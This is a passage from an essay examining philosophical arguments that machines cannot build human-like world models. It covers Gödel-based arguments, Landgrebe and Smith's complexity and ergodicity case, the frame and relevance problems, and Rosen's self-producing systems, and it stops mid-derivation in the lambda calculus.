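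Noise removes the advantage that infinite precision would give an analogue network. If random disturbances shift a signal by about a thousandth, the network can recover only about three decimal digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that analogue networks with realistic noise can do no more than a machine with a fixed, finite memory, which is less than a Turing machine can do. Nerve cells are noisy, so infinite precision is an unlikely source of human insight.

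### AI and mathematics in 2026

Some appeals to insight are less formal. Feferman points out that mathematicians use hunches, experience and inspiration to find proofs rather than searching through every possible one, and he thought machines could not share this kind of understanding. When he wrote that in 1995, few people could have named a computer program that did original mathematics in anything like the same way.

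AI systems can now solve research-level mathematics problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of such problems from the institute Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. AI systems have also settled some of the open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728.

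In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

These results make it hard to maintain that finding a proof takes an insight that computers lack, but they don't affect the in-principle argument. Lucas accepted in 1961 that machines might outdo people at nearly everything, since he needed only one statement per machine that it could never produce as true. Solving more problems doesn't rule out such a statement, because a proof in Lean is still a proof in a formal system, which has a Gödel statement like any other.

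### Gödel statements and falling cups

If Lucas and Penrose are right about mathematicians, does it follow that the woman in the kitchen needs a non-computable process to predict what her cup will do?

Gödel's theorem causes no difficulty for the mathematics of falling cups. Feferman reports that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be formalised in a system reducible to Peano arithmetic, and a computer can work with that system. The computer could not prove the system's Gödel statement within it, but nobody has found a fact about falling cups that depends on that statement. Lucas himself concedes that the question the machine fails on is niggling, even trivial, and that a machine could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour.

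The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a broader doubt in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), his review of Penrose. As Penrose describes the objection, everything a person ever says and does is finite, so some program could produce it all. Penrose replied that a table of stored answers would have to be absurdly large, and that somebody with understanding would have to fill it in. That is a fair reply to a look-up table, but a program can also predict how cups behave by simulating gravity and friction, which takes little storage and covers cups that nobody has listed.

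Penrose's best response is probably that understanding is a single, general faculty. On this view, mathematics is merely where we can prove that the faculty is not computable, and the woman uses the same faculty when she moves the cup. If so, her world model would come from a process that digital computers lack. But a computable process might still predict equally well. She needs to know only roughly where the cup will land and whether it is likely to break, and she sometimes gets even that wrong. To show that her model depends on something non-computable, Penrose would need an everyday prediction that people make reliably and no program could make, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide an example.

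## The view that the brain is too complex to model

Penrose thinks the brain does something that no Turing machine could compute. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make an argument that doesn't depend on this claim. They accept that the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics, but argue that a computer can only run mathematical models and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of anything as complex as a brain.

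Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, set out an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
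4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general abilities of a crow. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics.

Landgrebe and Smith think that training a neural network doesn't get around step 4, because a trained network is still a very long equation, even though nobody wrote it by hand. They call this "implicit" mathematics in *Why machines do not understand* (2023). Faster chips don't help either, because they don't supply an adequate model to run.

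### Logic systems and complex systems

In *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) define a system as a collection of material things that interact. We choose where its boundary lies and how finely to divide it. If we take the Sun and planets as a system and ignore the rest of the universe, Newton's law of gravity predicts their movements very well. They use the term "logic system" for a system whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations, and the solar system is close to being one.

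They give complex systems these properties in their paper of October 2026:

- **Evolutionary character.** The system changes its own parts and the ways they interact.
- **Dependent interactions.** What one part does depends on what other parts are doing.
- **Force overlay.** Several forces, or several effects of one force, act on the same parts at once, and we can't write equations that combine them accurately.
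- **Non-equilibrium dynamics.** Energy keeps flowing through the system. A brain in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.
- **Context dependence.** The same event has different effects in different circumstances.
- **No stable phase space.** A phase space is the set of all states a system could be in. For a pendulum, it contains every combination of position and speed. In a complex system, new kinds of state keep appearing.

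The book adds that complex systems are non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. For example, a remark at dinner may make sense only because of something a guest said an hour earlier. This alone is not much of an obstacle, because a program can keep a record of the conversation.

Rapaport objects that the book practically defines a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict reliably. Step 4 is then true almost by definition, so the argument depends on step 5. He also points out that the complex-systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

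The 2026 paper also counts all of inanimate nature as complex. Engineers predict the behaviour of inanimate things every day, so it is hard to see how complexity could rule out useful models. People plan harvests around weather forecasts, which Landgrebe and Smith describe as partial emulations of the weather. They need a reason why partial models would not be enough for intelligence, and they look for it in a statistical property called ergodicity.

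### Two kinds of average

Suppose we record a quantity X at each step of a process. We can average it over time along one history. We can also average it over all the histories the process might have had, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the expected value, E[X]. The process is ergodic with respect to X if these averages agree in the long run:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n → E[X] as n → ∞

For a quantity that varies continuously, an integral over time replaces the sum. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Over a long enough time, any one molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following it would give us the same information as a snapshot of all the molecules. They say this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

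A process is non-ergodic if the average along one history can differ from the average over all histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth over all possible players grows by 5 percent a round.

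After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four players have lost money. In a long game, a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so in the long run she loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, a player who got 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents, but a few extremely lucky players raise the average over all possible players to about $13,150.

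Urging her to play because average wealth was rising would be bad advice. But the game is easy to learn. Someone who watched a single player for a few hundred rounds would see the two factors come up about equally often and could work out all these results. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. If so, those systems are hard to predict because they lack patterns, and a process can be non-ergodic and still have patterns, as the gamble does.

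### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to argue that machines can't learn reliably from past data. The spam filter, an example from their earlier work, is a convenient way to see how. A program receives n old emails, x₁ to xₙ, together with a person's verdict on each, y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the filter, f, to reduce its average error on these emails:

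R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here ℓ measures how far the filter's verdict is from the person's. The user cares about a different number, the expected error on emails that haven't arrived yet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a spam filter's error on old emails will be close to its expected error on new ones. One condition is that the old and new emails come from the same probability distribution. If spammers change their methods, this condition fails, and a filter that made almost no mistakes in training may let most of the new spam through. A change between the kind of data a system learned from and the kind it is used on is called distribution shift.

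Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex and therefore non-ergodic, so the data a machine receives in use will always differ in distribution from its training data. If they are right, no sample of past human behaviour could be adequate, however large.

Distribution shift is a problem for machines. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a language model can be very convincing on questions that resemble its training text, but may invent journal articles or Swiss valleys when the questions are unfamiliar. Saba (2022), in a review of their book that is also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, describes a case where the machines cause the shift. Engineers train self-driving cars on today's traffic, but having many such cars on the road may change how traffic works. Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level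 AI.

### A coin that stays the same

However, a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. Suppose a man has two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. He picks one at random and tosses only that coin from then on. If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, the expected value at every toss, over all possible histories, is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5. But in any one history, the long-run average will be 0.3 or 0.7 rather than 0.5, so the process is non-ergodic.

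Yet its statistics don't change. The thousandth toss has the same probabilities as the first, and the man is still tossing the same coin, so a learner can soon work out which one it is. Suppose the learner knows about the two coins, starts by treating them as equally likely, and sees seven heads in the first ten tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds after ten tosses are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The learner now gives the next toss a 69 percent chance of landing heads, close to the 70 percent the man would give if he knew he had picked the 0.7 coin.

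Non-ergodicity does cause trouble when a machine trained on one history is used on another. A learner trained only on the 0.7 coin will start with the wrong predictions for the 0.3 coin. But it can correct itself by watching the new tosses, and a learner trained on enough coins to show that they differ will do so faster. Distribution shift can also happen without non-ergodicity. A heating controller trained only in July may fail in January, even in a climate whose long-term averages are steady.

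So Landgrebe and Smith need a further premise, roughly that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no program could learn to anticipate or adjust to. They seem to believe this. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of their book, quotes them as saying that complex systems produce data from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution." The definition of ergodicity doesn't support this premise, though the coin example doesn't refute it.

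The premise must also be consistent with what people can do. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation," and this is what we call intelligence. But the woman in the kitchen is prepared. She may never have seen this particular cup, but she has spent years among cups and tables, and evolution prepared her ancestors for a world with gravity. This preparation helps her only because some patterns last long enough for a brain to use them, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program could use them too. The equations for training error can't show this, because they apply to any learner that works from a sample of the past, whatever it is made of.

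The lack of a guarantee that this will work also doesn't mean that it won't. The woman has no guarantee that the next cup will behave like the last one, and sometimes it doesn't.

Conversation was the original test case. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no machine could master human dialogue, because no known type of mathematical model fitted it, it varied too much for anyone to collect enough examples, and much of what people mean never appears in a transcript. At the time, they could fairly say that no machine had come close. Their book repeated that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport, who doesn't think ChatGPT understands anything, wrote in 2023 that it arguably does respond this way. If he is right, human conversation has more learnable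 patterns than Landgrebe and Smith expected.

### Predicting a cup and predicting a brain

Steps 2 and 3 of the main argument require a model that predicts what a brain will do, which would be hard to build. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all their connections, but the Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that they still can't model its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith observe that a standard neuroscience textbook of 1,696 pages contains almost no mathematics.

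To move a cup, a woman or a robot needs a model of the cup and the table, which are much simpler than a brain. The woman can even predict that a guest is about to reach for the cup without knowing what any of his neurons are doing. If people can predict one another with such partial models, it is unclear why a machine would need a complete one.

Rapaport's main objection is that perfect emulation isn't necessary. There is no generic human brain to copy, and people differ a good deal in what they can do. A machine would only have to come within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but no human driver has that. Rapaport adds that a model must leave things out to be useful. He cites the physicist Frank Wilczek, who says that a description of every atom in a hot-air balloon would only distract the pilot.

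Landgrebe and Smith reply that human behaviour depends on the whole system functioning. Alcohol and other drugs disturb only some of the brain's processes, yet they impair thought. This is good evidence that human thought depends on those processes, but weaker evidence that every intelligent system needs them. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car doesn't have one. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer similarly points out that the brain manages much more than intelligence, and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to reproduce.

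In a passage of the book that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality." Rapaport reads this as a point about computation time, but it sounds more like a point about growing errors. An error of one part in a thousand that doubles every day will be as large as the quantity itself in ten days. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict a particular brain far into the future.

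However, a model can diverge from the system it imitates and still do the same kind of thing. A weather model run for a simulated year can't predict whether it will rain in Paris next 3 March, but it can still produce realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, a model of the woman's brain might soon be thinking about lunch while she is thinking about the cup. It would no longer predict her thoughts, but it might still be able to reason about cups. Step 3 treats predicting a brain's thoughts and reproducing its abilities as the same requirement, but an engineer who wanted an intelligent machine would need only the second.

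### New mathematics

Saba accepts that no known mathematics can describe the mind, but says that someone may yet discover mathematics that can. Landgrebe and Smith compare this to hoping for a perpetual motion machine. They answer that it would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg both concluded that such a discovery would never be made.

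Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and the comparison with perpetual motion does seem weak. A law of physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has stated a law of mathematics that rules out an adequate model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith were more careful in 2019, when they wrote that modelling human intentions was impossible "given our current mathematics."

Saba also objects that we can build systems that we can't model. In the programming language LISP, someone can write a program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. No general method could predict what every such program will do, because that method would also solve the halting problem. Yet these programs run on ordinary computers. Rapaport makes a similar point about steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith use as an example of a system with overlapping forces. People built them without a full mathematical analysis.

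Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that a LISP program, however surprising, is still a logic system, since a computer runs it by fixed rules. But this doesn't justify step 3. If engineers can make something whose behaviour they can't predict, they might make an intelligent machine without first having a model that predicts how an intelligent system will behave. They already train networks without being able to predict what the networks will learn.

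### "Never" after the 2026 paper

Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that they mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as with the halting problem. Rapaport replies that they never offer a mathematical proof, only evidence that no known method works.

In their October 2026 paper, they seem to concede much of this. They assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of models of complex systems, not that such a system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known." But they still describe AGI as mathematically impossible.

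The halting problem is impossible to solve in a much stronger sense, because even a complete description of every program would not help. By their own account, a computer could run a complete description of a brain. So their claim is now that computing a brain is impossible with the mathematics we know, or too hard in practice, rather than logically impossible.

It may never be practical to build a complete model of one particular brain. By their estimate, a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring all of that. A machine will therefore probably never be able to predict exactly what the woman will think or do for the rest of the day, but her closest friends can't either, and they have good human world models.

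## The view that no algorithm can find what is relevant

The woman in the kitchen can save the cup without a complete model of anything, but she has to notice it and ignore the hum of the fridge, the date and the number of tiles on the floor. Some philosophers and biologists think no computer program can do this. The relevance problem is how to pick out what matters in a situation, which has to happen before any reasoning about it can begin. It grew out of a narrower difficulty in early AI.

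### The frame problem

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. To prove that a man could telephone a friend, they had to add an assumption that he would still have his telephone after looking up the number. They called this the frame problem, the problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

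The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that it is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add rules that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000.

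Researchers wanted instead a single rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a fact in classical logic never removes a conclusion, and the rule has endless exceptions. Moving an object into a pot of paint, for example, changes its colour. So researchers developed logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

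Philosophers saw a wider problem in how a robot could tell which facts to reconsider without going through them all. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it has to update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup, but not its record of the temperature. Which facts matter also depends on the task. The robot needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking."

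Fast computers don't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has thought to search for that combination.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI on similar grounds since the 1960s. He argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. Someone driving to work or recognising a friend responds to the situation as a whole, without considering alternatives. If a programmer wrote rules for what matters in each context, the program would first have to recognise the context. To do that, it would need rules for which features of the context matter, and those would depend on a wider context, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts."

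This was a good objection to the programs of his day, which relied on facts and rules that programmers wrote by hand. It is weaker against neural networks, because nobody writes rules of relevance into them. The newer arguments are meant to cover every algorithm, including trained neural networks.

### Small worlds and large worlds

These arguments use a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published a theory of rational decisions in 1954. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1, washing a saucer subtracts 0.5, and the sixth egg has a one in five chance of being rotten. Using the bowl is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, because a rotten egg would ruin the whole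 omelette. Throwing the egg away is worth 5. Using the saucer is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3 on average, so she should use the saucer.

The cook is in a small world, where someone has already listed every option, every state the world might be in and every outcome. In a large world, nobody supplies the lists. She might borrow an egg from a neighbour, or remember that her guest hates omelettes. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, hold that organisms live in a large world and algorithms only ever in small ones. They argue roughly as follows:

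1. Before anyone can solve a problem by rules, they must settle what the goal is, which features matter and which actions to consider. Rules of thumb don't avoid this, because people have to recognise the situations where they work.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter. There may be infinitely many, since there is no end to the ways of dividing up a situation.
3. Relevant features have no property in common by which a program could recognise them.
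4. A program that searched for the relevant features would need a search space, meaning a set of candidates. Choosing that space would be another search, which would need a space of its own, and so on forever.
5. An algorithm works only within a frame that someone has specified. Giving it several frames, with rules for switching between them, only makes a larger frame.
6. Living things, from bacteria to people, do find what is relevant.
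7. So finding what is relevant is not an algorithmic process.

They attribute the ability to the way living things produce and maintain themselves, which they think gives organisms goals of their own.

Step 3 seems true, but it doesn't rule out much. Good chess moves have no property in common either, since a move that wins in one position can lose in another. Chess programs find good moves anyway, because they evaluate each move together with the position.

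Language models do something similar with words through a mechanism called attention. To predict the next word, the model scores each earlier word based on that word and the current one, then weights each earlier word in proportion to *e* raised to its score. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79 percent of the weight and the others about 11 percent each. The same word can score high in one sentence and low in another. Nobody gave the model a list of important words or a property that they share.

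This is only a small part of the relevance problem, because the model is given the words it weighs, whereas the woman has to find the cup in a kitchen that nobody has divided into words.

### An engine block and a coconut

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes the argument about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out.

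Their main example is an engine block. Engineers design it to propel a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and its corners can crack coconuts. These uses don't follow from one another, since being heavy enough to serve as a paperweight doesn't imply having a hard corner. Roli and his co-authors conclude that nobody can list all the uses in advance, and that "algorithms cannot jury-rig." Roli, Patra and Kauffman later add, in *The creation of information* (2025), that taking up an affordance creates a new space of possibilities. For example, someone who has put wine in an engine block might then think of selling engine blocks to restaurants.

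A planning program could work out that the block can crack coconuts if its programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues say that the programmer, not the program, would then have discovered this use.

They also consider a robot that learns by trial. It might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp, but it would need some way to know that this matters and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and the coconut stays shut until the last one, the robot gets no sign that it is making progress. They think it could succeed only by luck. New Caledonian crows, by contrast, can solve tool problems that take several steps.

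Learning from a reward that comes only at the end is hard for real robots too, but the robot in this example seems to know almost nothing when it starts. A person who had never handled anything hard would also struggle with a coconut. A robot with a world model trained on thousands of other collisions could predict what would happen if it swung the coconut against the corner, and compare that with pushing the block to the left. It would need only a fair estimate of what hard corners do to shells, and wouldn't have to deduce this use of the block from its use as a paperweight.

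The impossibility of listing every use of an engine block matters less than it seems to. Given an absurd amount of time, a computer could print every string of up to 200 characters, including every use that anyone could describe in that space, but the good ideas would be lost among the nonsense. A program needs a way to come up with promising uses and judge them, which it could have without a complete list.

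### What training fixes in advance

Roli and colleagues argue that a trained network has a fixed, though only implicit, ontology, meaning a stock of things and properties it can represent. Engineers choose the data, the variables and the measure of success, so the network can find correlations only among variables they defined. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that a model's "digital ontology" includes every correlation in its data, however subtle, because all of them are already there.

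Engineers do fix the form of the input. A colour camera with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce 256³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different images, a number with more than seven million digits. These include every photograph the camera could take of an engine block, though nobody had to list engine blocks in advance. The network forms its own intermediate features during training, such as detectors for edges and corners, and engineers often have trouble working out what they are.

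If a fixed form of input is enough to confine a system to a small world, people are confined to one too. The woman's eyes have a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and she didn't choose what they respond to. If "fixed in advance" also covers any pattern hidden in the data, then everything a child learns by watching cups fall was fixed in advance by the light that reached her eyes. In that sense, being fixed in advance doesn't distinguish machines from people.

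Roli and colleagues also say that all algorithms operate deductively. Each step of a program does follow from its rules, but the program's predictions about the world may not be deductions. For example, the program with a single weight did its arithmetic exactly, but after one step of training it still predicted too short a slide for the cup. Because that prediction was false, it could not have been deduced from true facts about cups. It was a guess, and the next step of training improved it.

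### Where the regress stops

Step 4 is the most general part of the argument, and it seems to apply to brains as much as to computers. If every choice of what to consider required an earlier choice, the woman would never reach the cup. Since she does, something in her must determine what she considers without a further choice.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people often overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee. This suggests that a robot could stop looking at some point, as people do, and accept some mistakes. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how to choose the right point to stop. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but we can't fully explain how brains do it either, and the lack of an explanation doesn't show that computers can't.

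Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman might have part of the answer. In Freeman's account, past experience gives the brain a set of attractors, which are patterns of activity it tends to settle into. A smell might push the brain towards one of these patterns without any rule about which smells matter.

A program can settle in this way too. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that does so. Suppose three units can each be +1 or −1, and the network has stored the pattern +1, +1, −1. The connection between any two units is the product of their stored values, so it is +1 between the first and second, and −1 between the third and each of the others. If the network starts at +1, −1, −1, the second unit is wrong. The input to that unit is (+1 × +1) + (−1 × −1) = 2, which is positive, so it switches to +1 and the network has recovered the pattern. It did this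 without searching for which pattern to consider. This is a toy example, but it shows that a regress of choices can end in an ordinary mechanism that a computer can run.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms avoid the regress by playing competing strategies against each other and continually adjusting them to the results, a process they compare to natural selection. Programs can also try competing strategies and keep the ones that work. Jaeger and colleagues reply that somebody else has to supply a program's goal, whereas an organism's goals are its own. That difference in where goals come from may be important, but a regress of search spaces stops just as well at a starting point supplied by an engineer as at one supplied by evolution.

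### Formalising relevance and matching it

The claim that relevance can't be completely formalised could mean that nobody can write down a definition of what is relevant in every possible situation, or that no program will respond to what is relevant as well as a person does. The first doesn't imply the second. For example, programs read handwritten postcodes even though nobody has written down a definition that covers every handwritten 7.

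Jaeger and colleagues seem to defend mainly the first claim. They allow that an algorithm could imitate the process of finding what is relevant, but say it would never capture all of it. In a footnote about a related theory of life, they add that the issue is whether such processes can be formalised, not whether they can be computed. Two years earlier, however, Roli and colleagues, including Jaeger, had concluded that some behaviours of organisms are not Turing-computable. To show that, they would need an example of a behaviour that no program could produce. Cracking a coconut on an engine block isn't one, since they explain how a program could arrive at it.

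Both papers appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Jaeger and colleagues ask why the world should be completely formalisable if even mathematics isn't. The analogy is suggestive, but it isn't a proof. Gödel showed how to construct an unprovable statement for each system his theorem covers. But neither paper shows how to construct, for any given program, a use for an object that an organism can find and the program can't.

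Roli and colleagues take the comparison further, saying that exceptions to number theory are exceedingly rare in practice and that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, though the process never ends. If so, each program may miss some uses, but another program could find them. People miss uses too, and most car owners, for example, have never thought of keeping wine in the engine.

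### Tests of unusual uses

Psychologists have long measured creativity by asking people for unusual uses of ordinary objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. On average, the chatbots' answers scored higher than the people's, although the best human answers matched or beat the best from the chatbots. This is weak evidence that the chatbots discovered anything, because such tests are common and the chatbots' training data may have included similar answers.

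Solving a practical problem is a harder test, because the proposed use has to work. Yufei Tian and colleagues wrote MacGyver, a set of more than 1,600 problems that require people or language models to use objects in unfamiliar ways. People did well on familiar tasks and badly where they lacked specialised knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed actions that were physically impossible. In EscapeBench, published in 2025, Cheng Qian and colleagues put language models into text versions of escape-room games, where players must find unusual uses for the objects they pick up. Without hints, the models completed only about 15 percent of a game on average. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the result fits the worry that listing unusual uses is easier than recognising which one would solve the problem.

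Robots have also improvised with real objects. In 2023, Mengdi Xu and colleagues connected a language model to a four-legged robot that had to cross a gap between two sofas. The system produced a plan for the robot to push a surfboard across the gap and walk over it. In 2025, Chunru Lin and colleagues described RobotSmith, which uses AI models to design new tools and plan how a robot should use them. It succeeded in 50 percent of attempts on average, compared with 11 percent for a method that picked from existing tools.

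In all these experiments, people set the goal, and designers chose which movements the robots could make. Roli and colleagues could therefore say that the machines were only exploring possibilities someone had given them. They concede that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency, and they defend their view by arguing that it explains more about living things. But if no experiment could distinguish the two, the imitation would find the uses that an organism finds, and would save the cup as reliably as the woman does.

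A fairer test of discovery would use objects invented after the model's training ended, with useful properties that no text describes. People and robots could handle the objects for the same length of time and then face a problem that nobody had mentioned. If people kept succeeding while robots kept failing even as their training improved, that would be some evidence for a special human ability to find what is relevant, though it wouldn't show that no algorithm could do the same.

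## The view that only self-producing organisms can know a world

Jaeger and colleagues think that organisms can find what is relevant because they make and maintain themselves. If this is right, a robot could learn to save cups and still not know a world, because nothing would matter to it. Some supporters of this view also make the mathematical claim that no computer can model a self-producing system.

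### How a cell makes itself

A living cell takes in nutrients and turns them into parts of itself. Proteins called enzymes steer this process by speeding up particular chemical reactions. Some of these reactions make the fats that form the cell's membrane, and others make enzymes to replace those that wear out. Enzymes work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right mixture of salts and water. The membrane maintains that mixture by controlling what passes in and out, so the membrane and the enzymes depend on each other.

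The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Jaeger explains it in terms of constraints, which are things that channel a process, as a membrane channels the flow of salts. In a cell, every constraint is a product of other constraints and helps to produce at least one more, an arrangement called organisational closure. The cell still needs food and energy from outside.

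A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while. Its heat melts wax, which travels up the wick and burns, giving off more heat. But the flame doesn't make the wick that holds it in place, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. A computer makes none of its working parts, and if a chip fails, someone has to replace it. Jaeger adds that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the genes carry the instructions for making the enzymes that read the genes.

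People are made of self-producing cells and laptops aren't, but it is less clear that a world model depends on that difference.

### Rosen's metabolism–repair system

The American biologist Robert Rosen tried to describe closure mathematically, beginning in 1958 and most fully in his book *Life Itself* (1991). He borrowed Aristotle's distinction between material and efficient causes. The material cause of a statue is the marble, and its efficient cause is the sculptor. In a cell, nutrients are material causes and enzymes are efficient causes.

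Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's system as three equations. The first describes metabolism:

B = f(A)

A is what the cell takes in, f is roughly its set of enzymes, and B is everything the cell makes from A. Since enzymes wear out, something has to make f. Rosen added a function, Φ, that rebuilds f from the products of metabolism. He called this "repair," though it is closer to replacement:

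f = Φ(B)

Now something has to make Φ. Rosen could have added another function to do this, but it would have needed a maker too, and so on forever. Instead he gave the job to B, which the cell already makes:

Φ = B(f)

This system now produces every part of itself that makes anything, so it needs no outside maker. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation" and thought it was the defining property of life.

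*The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) explains Rosen's reasoning for how B can be both a product and a function. Suppose there are only two possible repair functions, and that from a particular product, b, the first would build the set of enzymes f₁ and the second would build f₂. Then b and f₁ together determine that the repair function is the first one. In that sense, b acts as a function that takes f₁ and returns the repair function, Φ.

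This fails if both repair functions would build f₁ from b, which the first two equations allow. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) therefore treats closure as a postulate about organisms, not a consequence of the design of Rosen's system. López-Díaz and colleagues prefer a later version by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, which avoids the problem. The problem is a gap in Rosen's derivation and casts no doubt on the fact that cells make their own enzymes.

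### Can a computer model the loop?

Rosen claimed to have proved that a Turing machine cannot run a model of any system of this kind. He argued that a computer model has to split a part with two roles into two pieces, one for each role. Each piece then needs its own maker, which brings back the endless series of makers. Under his definition, a Turing machine simulates a function only if it stops with the answer on its tape, and a machine working through this series would never stop.

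Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, objected that the proof rests on unproved assumptions about machines. One is that analysing a whole mechanism and building it up from its parts are exactly opposite operations. They saw no hard argument that life can't be modelled as a computation, but they also knew of no convincing example of a living system in a computer.

Mossio and colleagues tried to show directly that a computer can handle the loop. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s and that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. For example, λx.x+1 is the function that adds 1 to its input, so (λx.x+1)4 is 5. A function can also take another function, or even itself, as input, which suits a system where B has to be both a product and a function.

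If fA means "f applied to A," Rosen's equations become fA = B, ΦB = f and Bf = Φ. Replacing B with fA, and Φ with (fA)f, leaves a single equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

The right-hand side is a recipe for building something out of f, and the equation requires the result to be f again. Call the recipe G, so that f = Gf. The lambda calculus has a standard way to solve this. Let W be the function that takes any x and returns G(xx), where xx is x applied to itself. Applying W to itself gives

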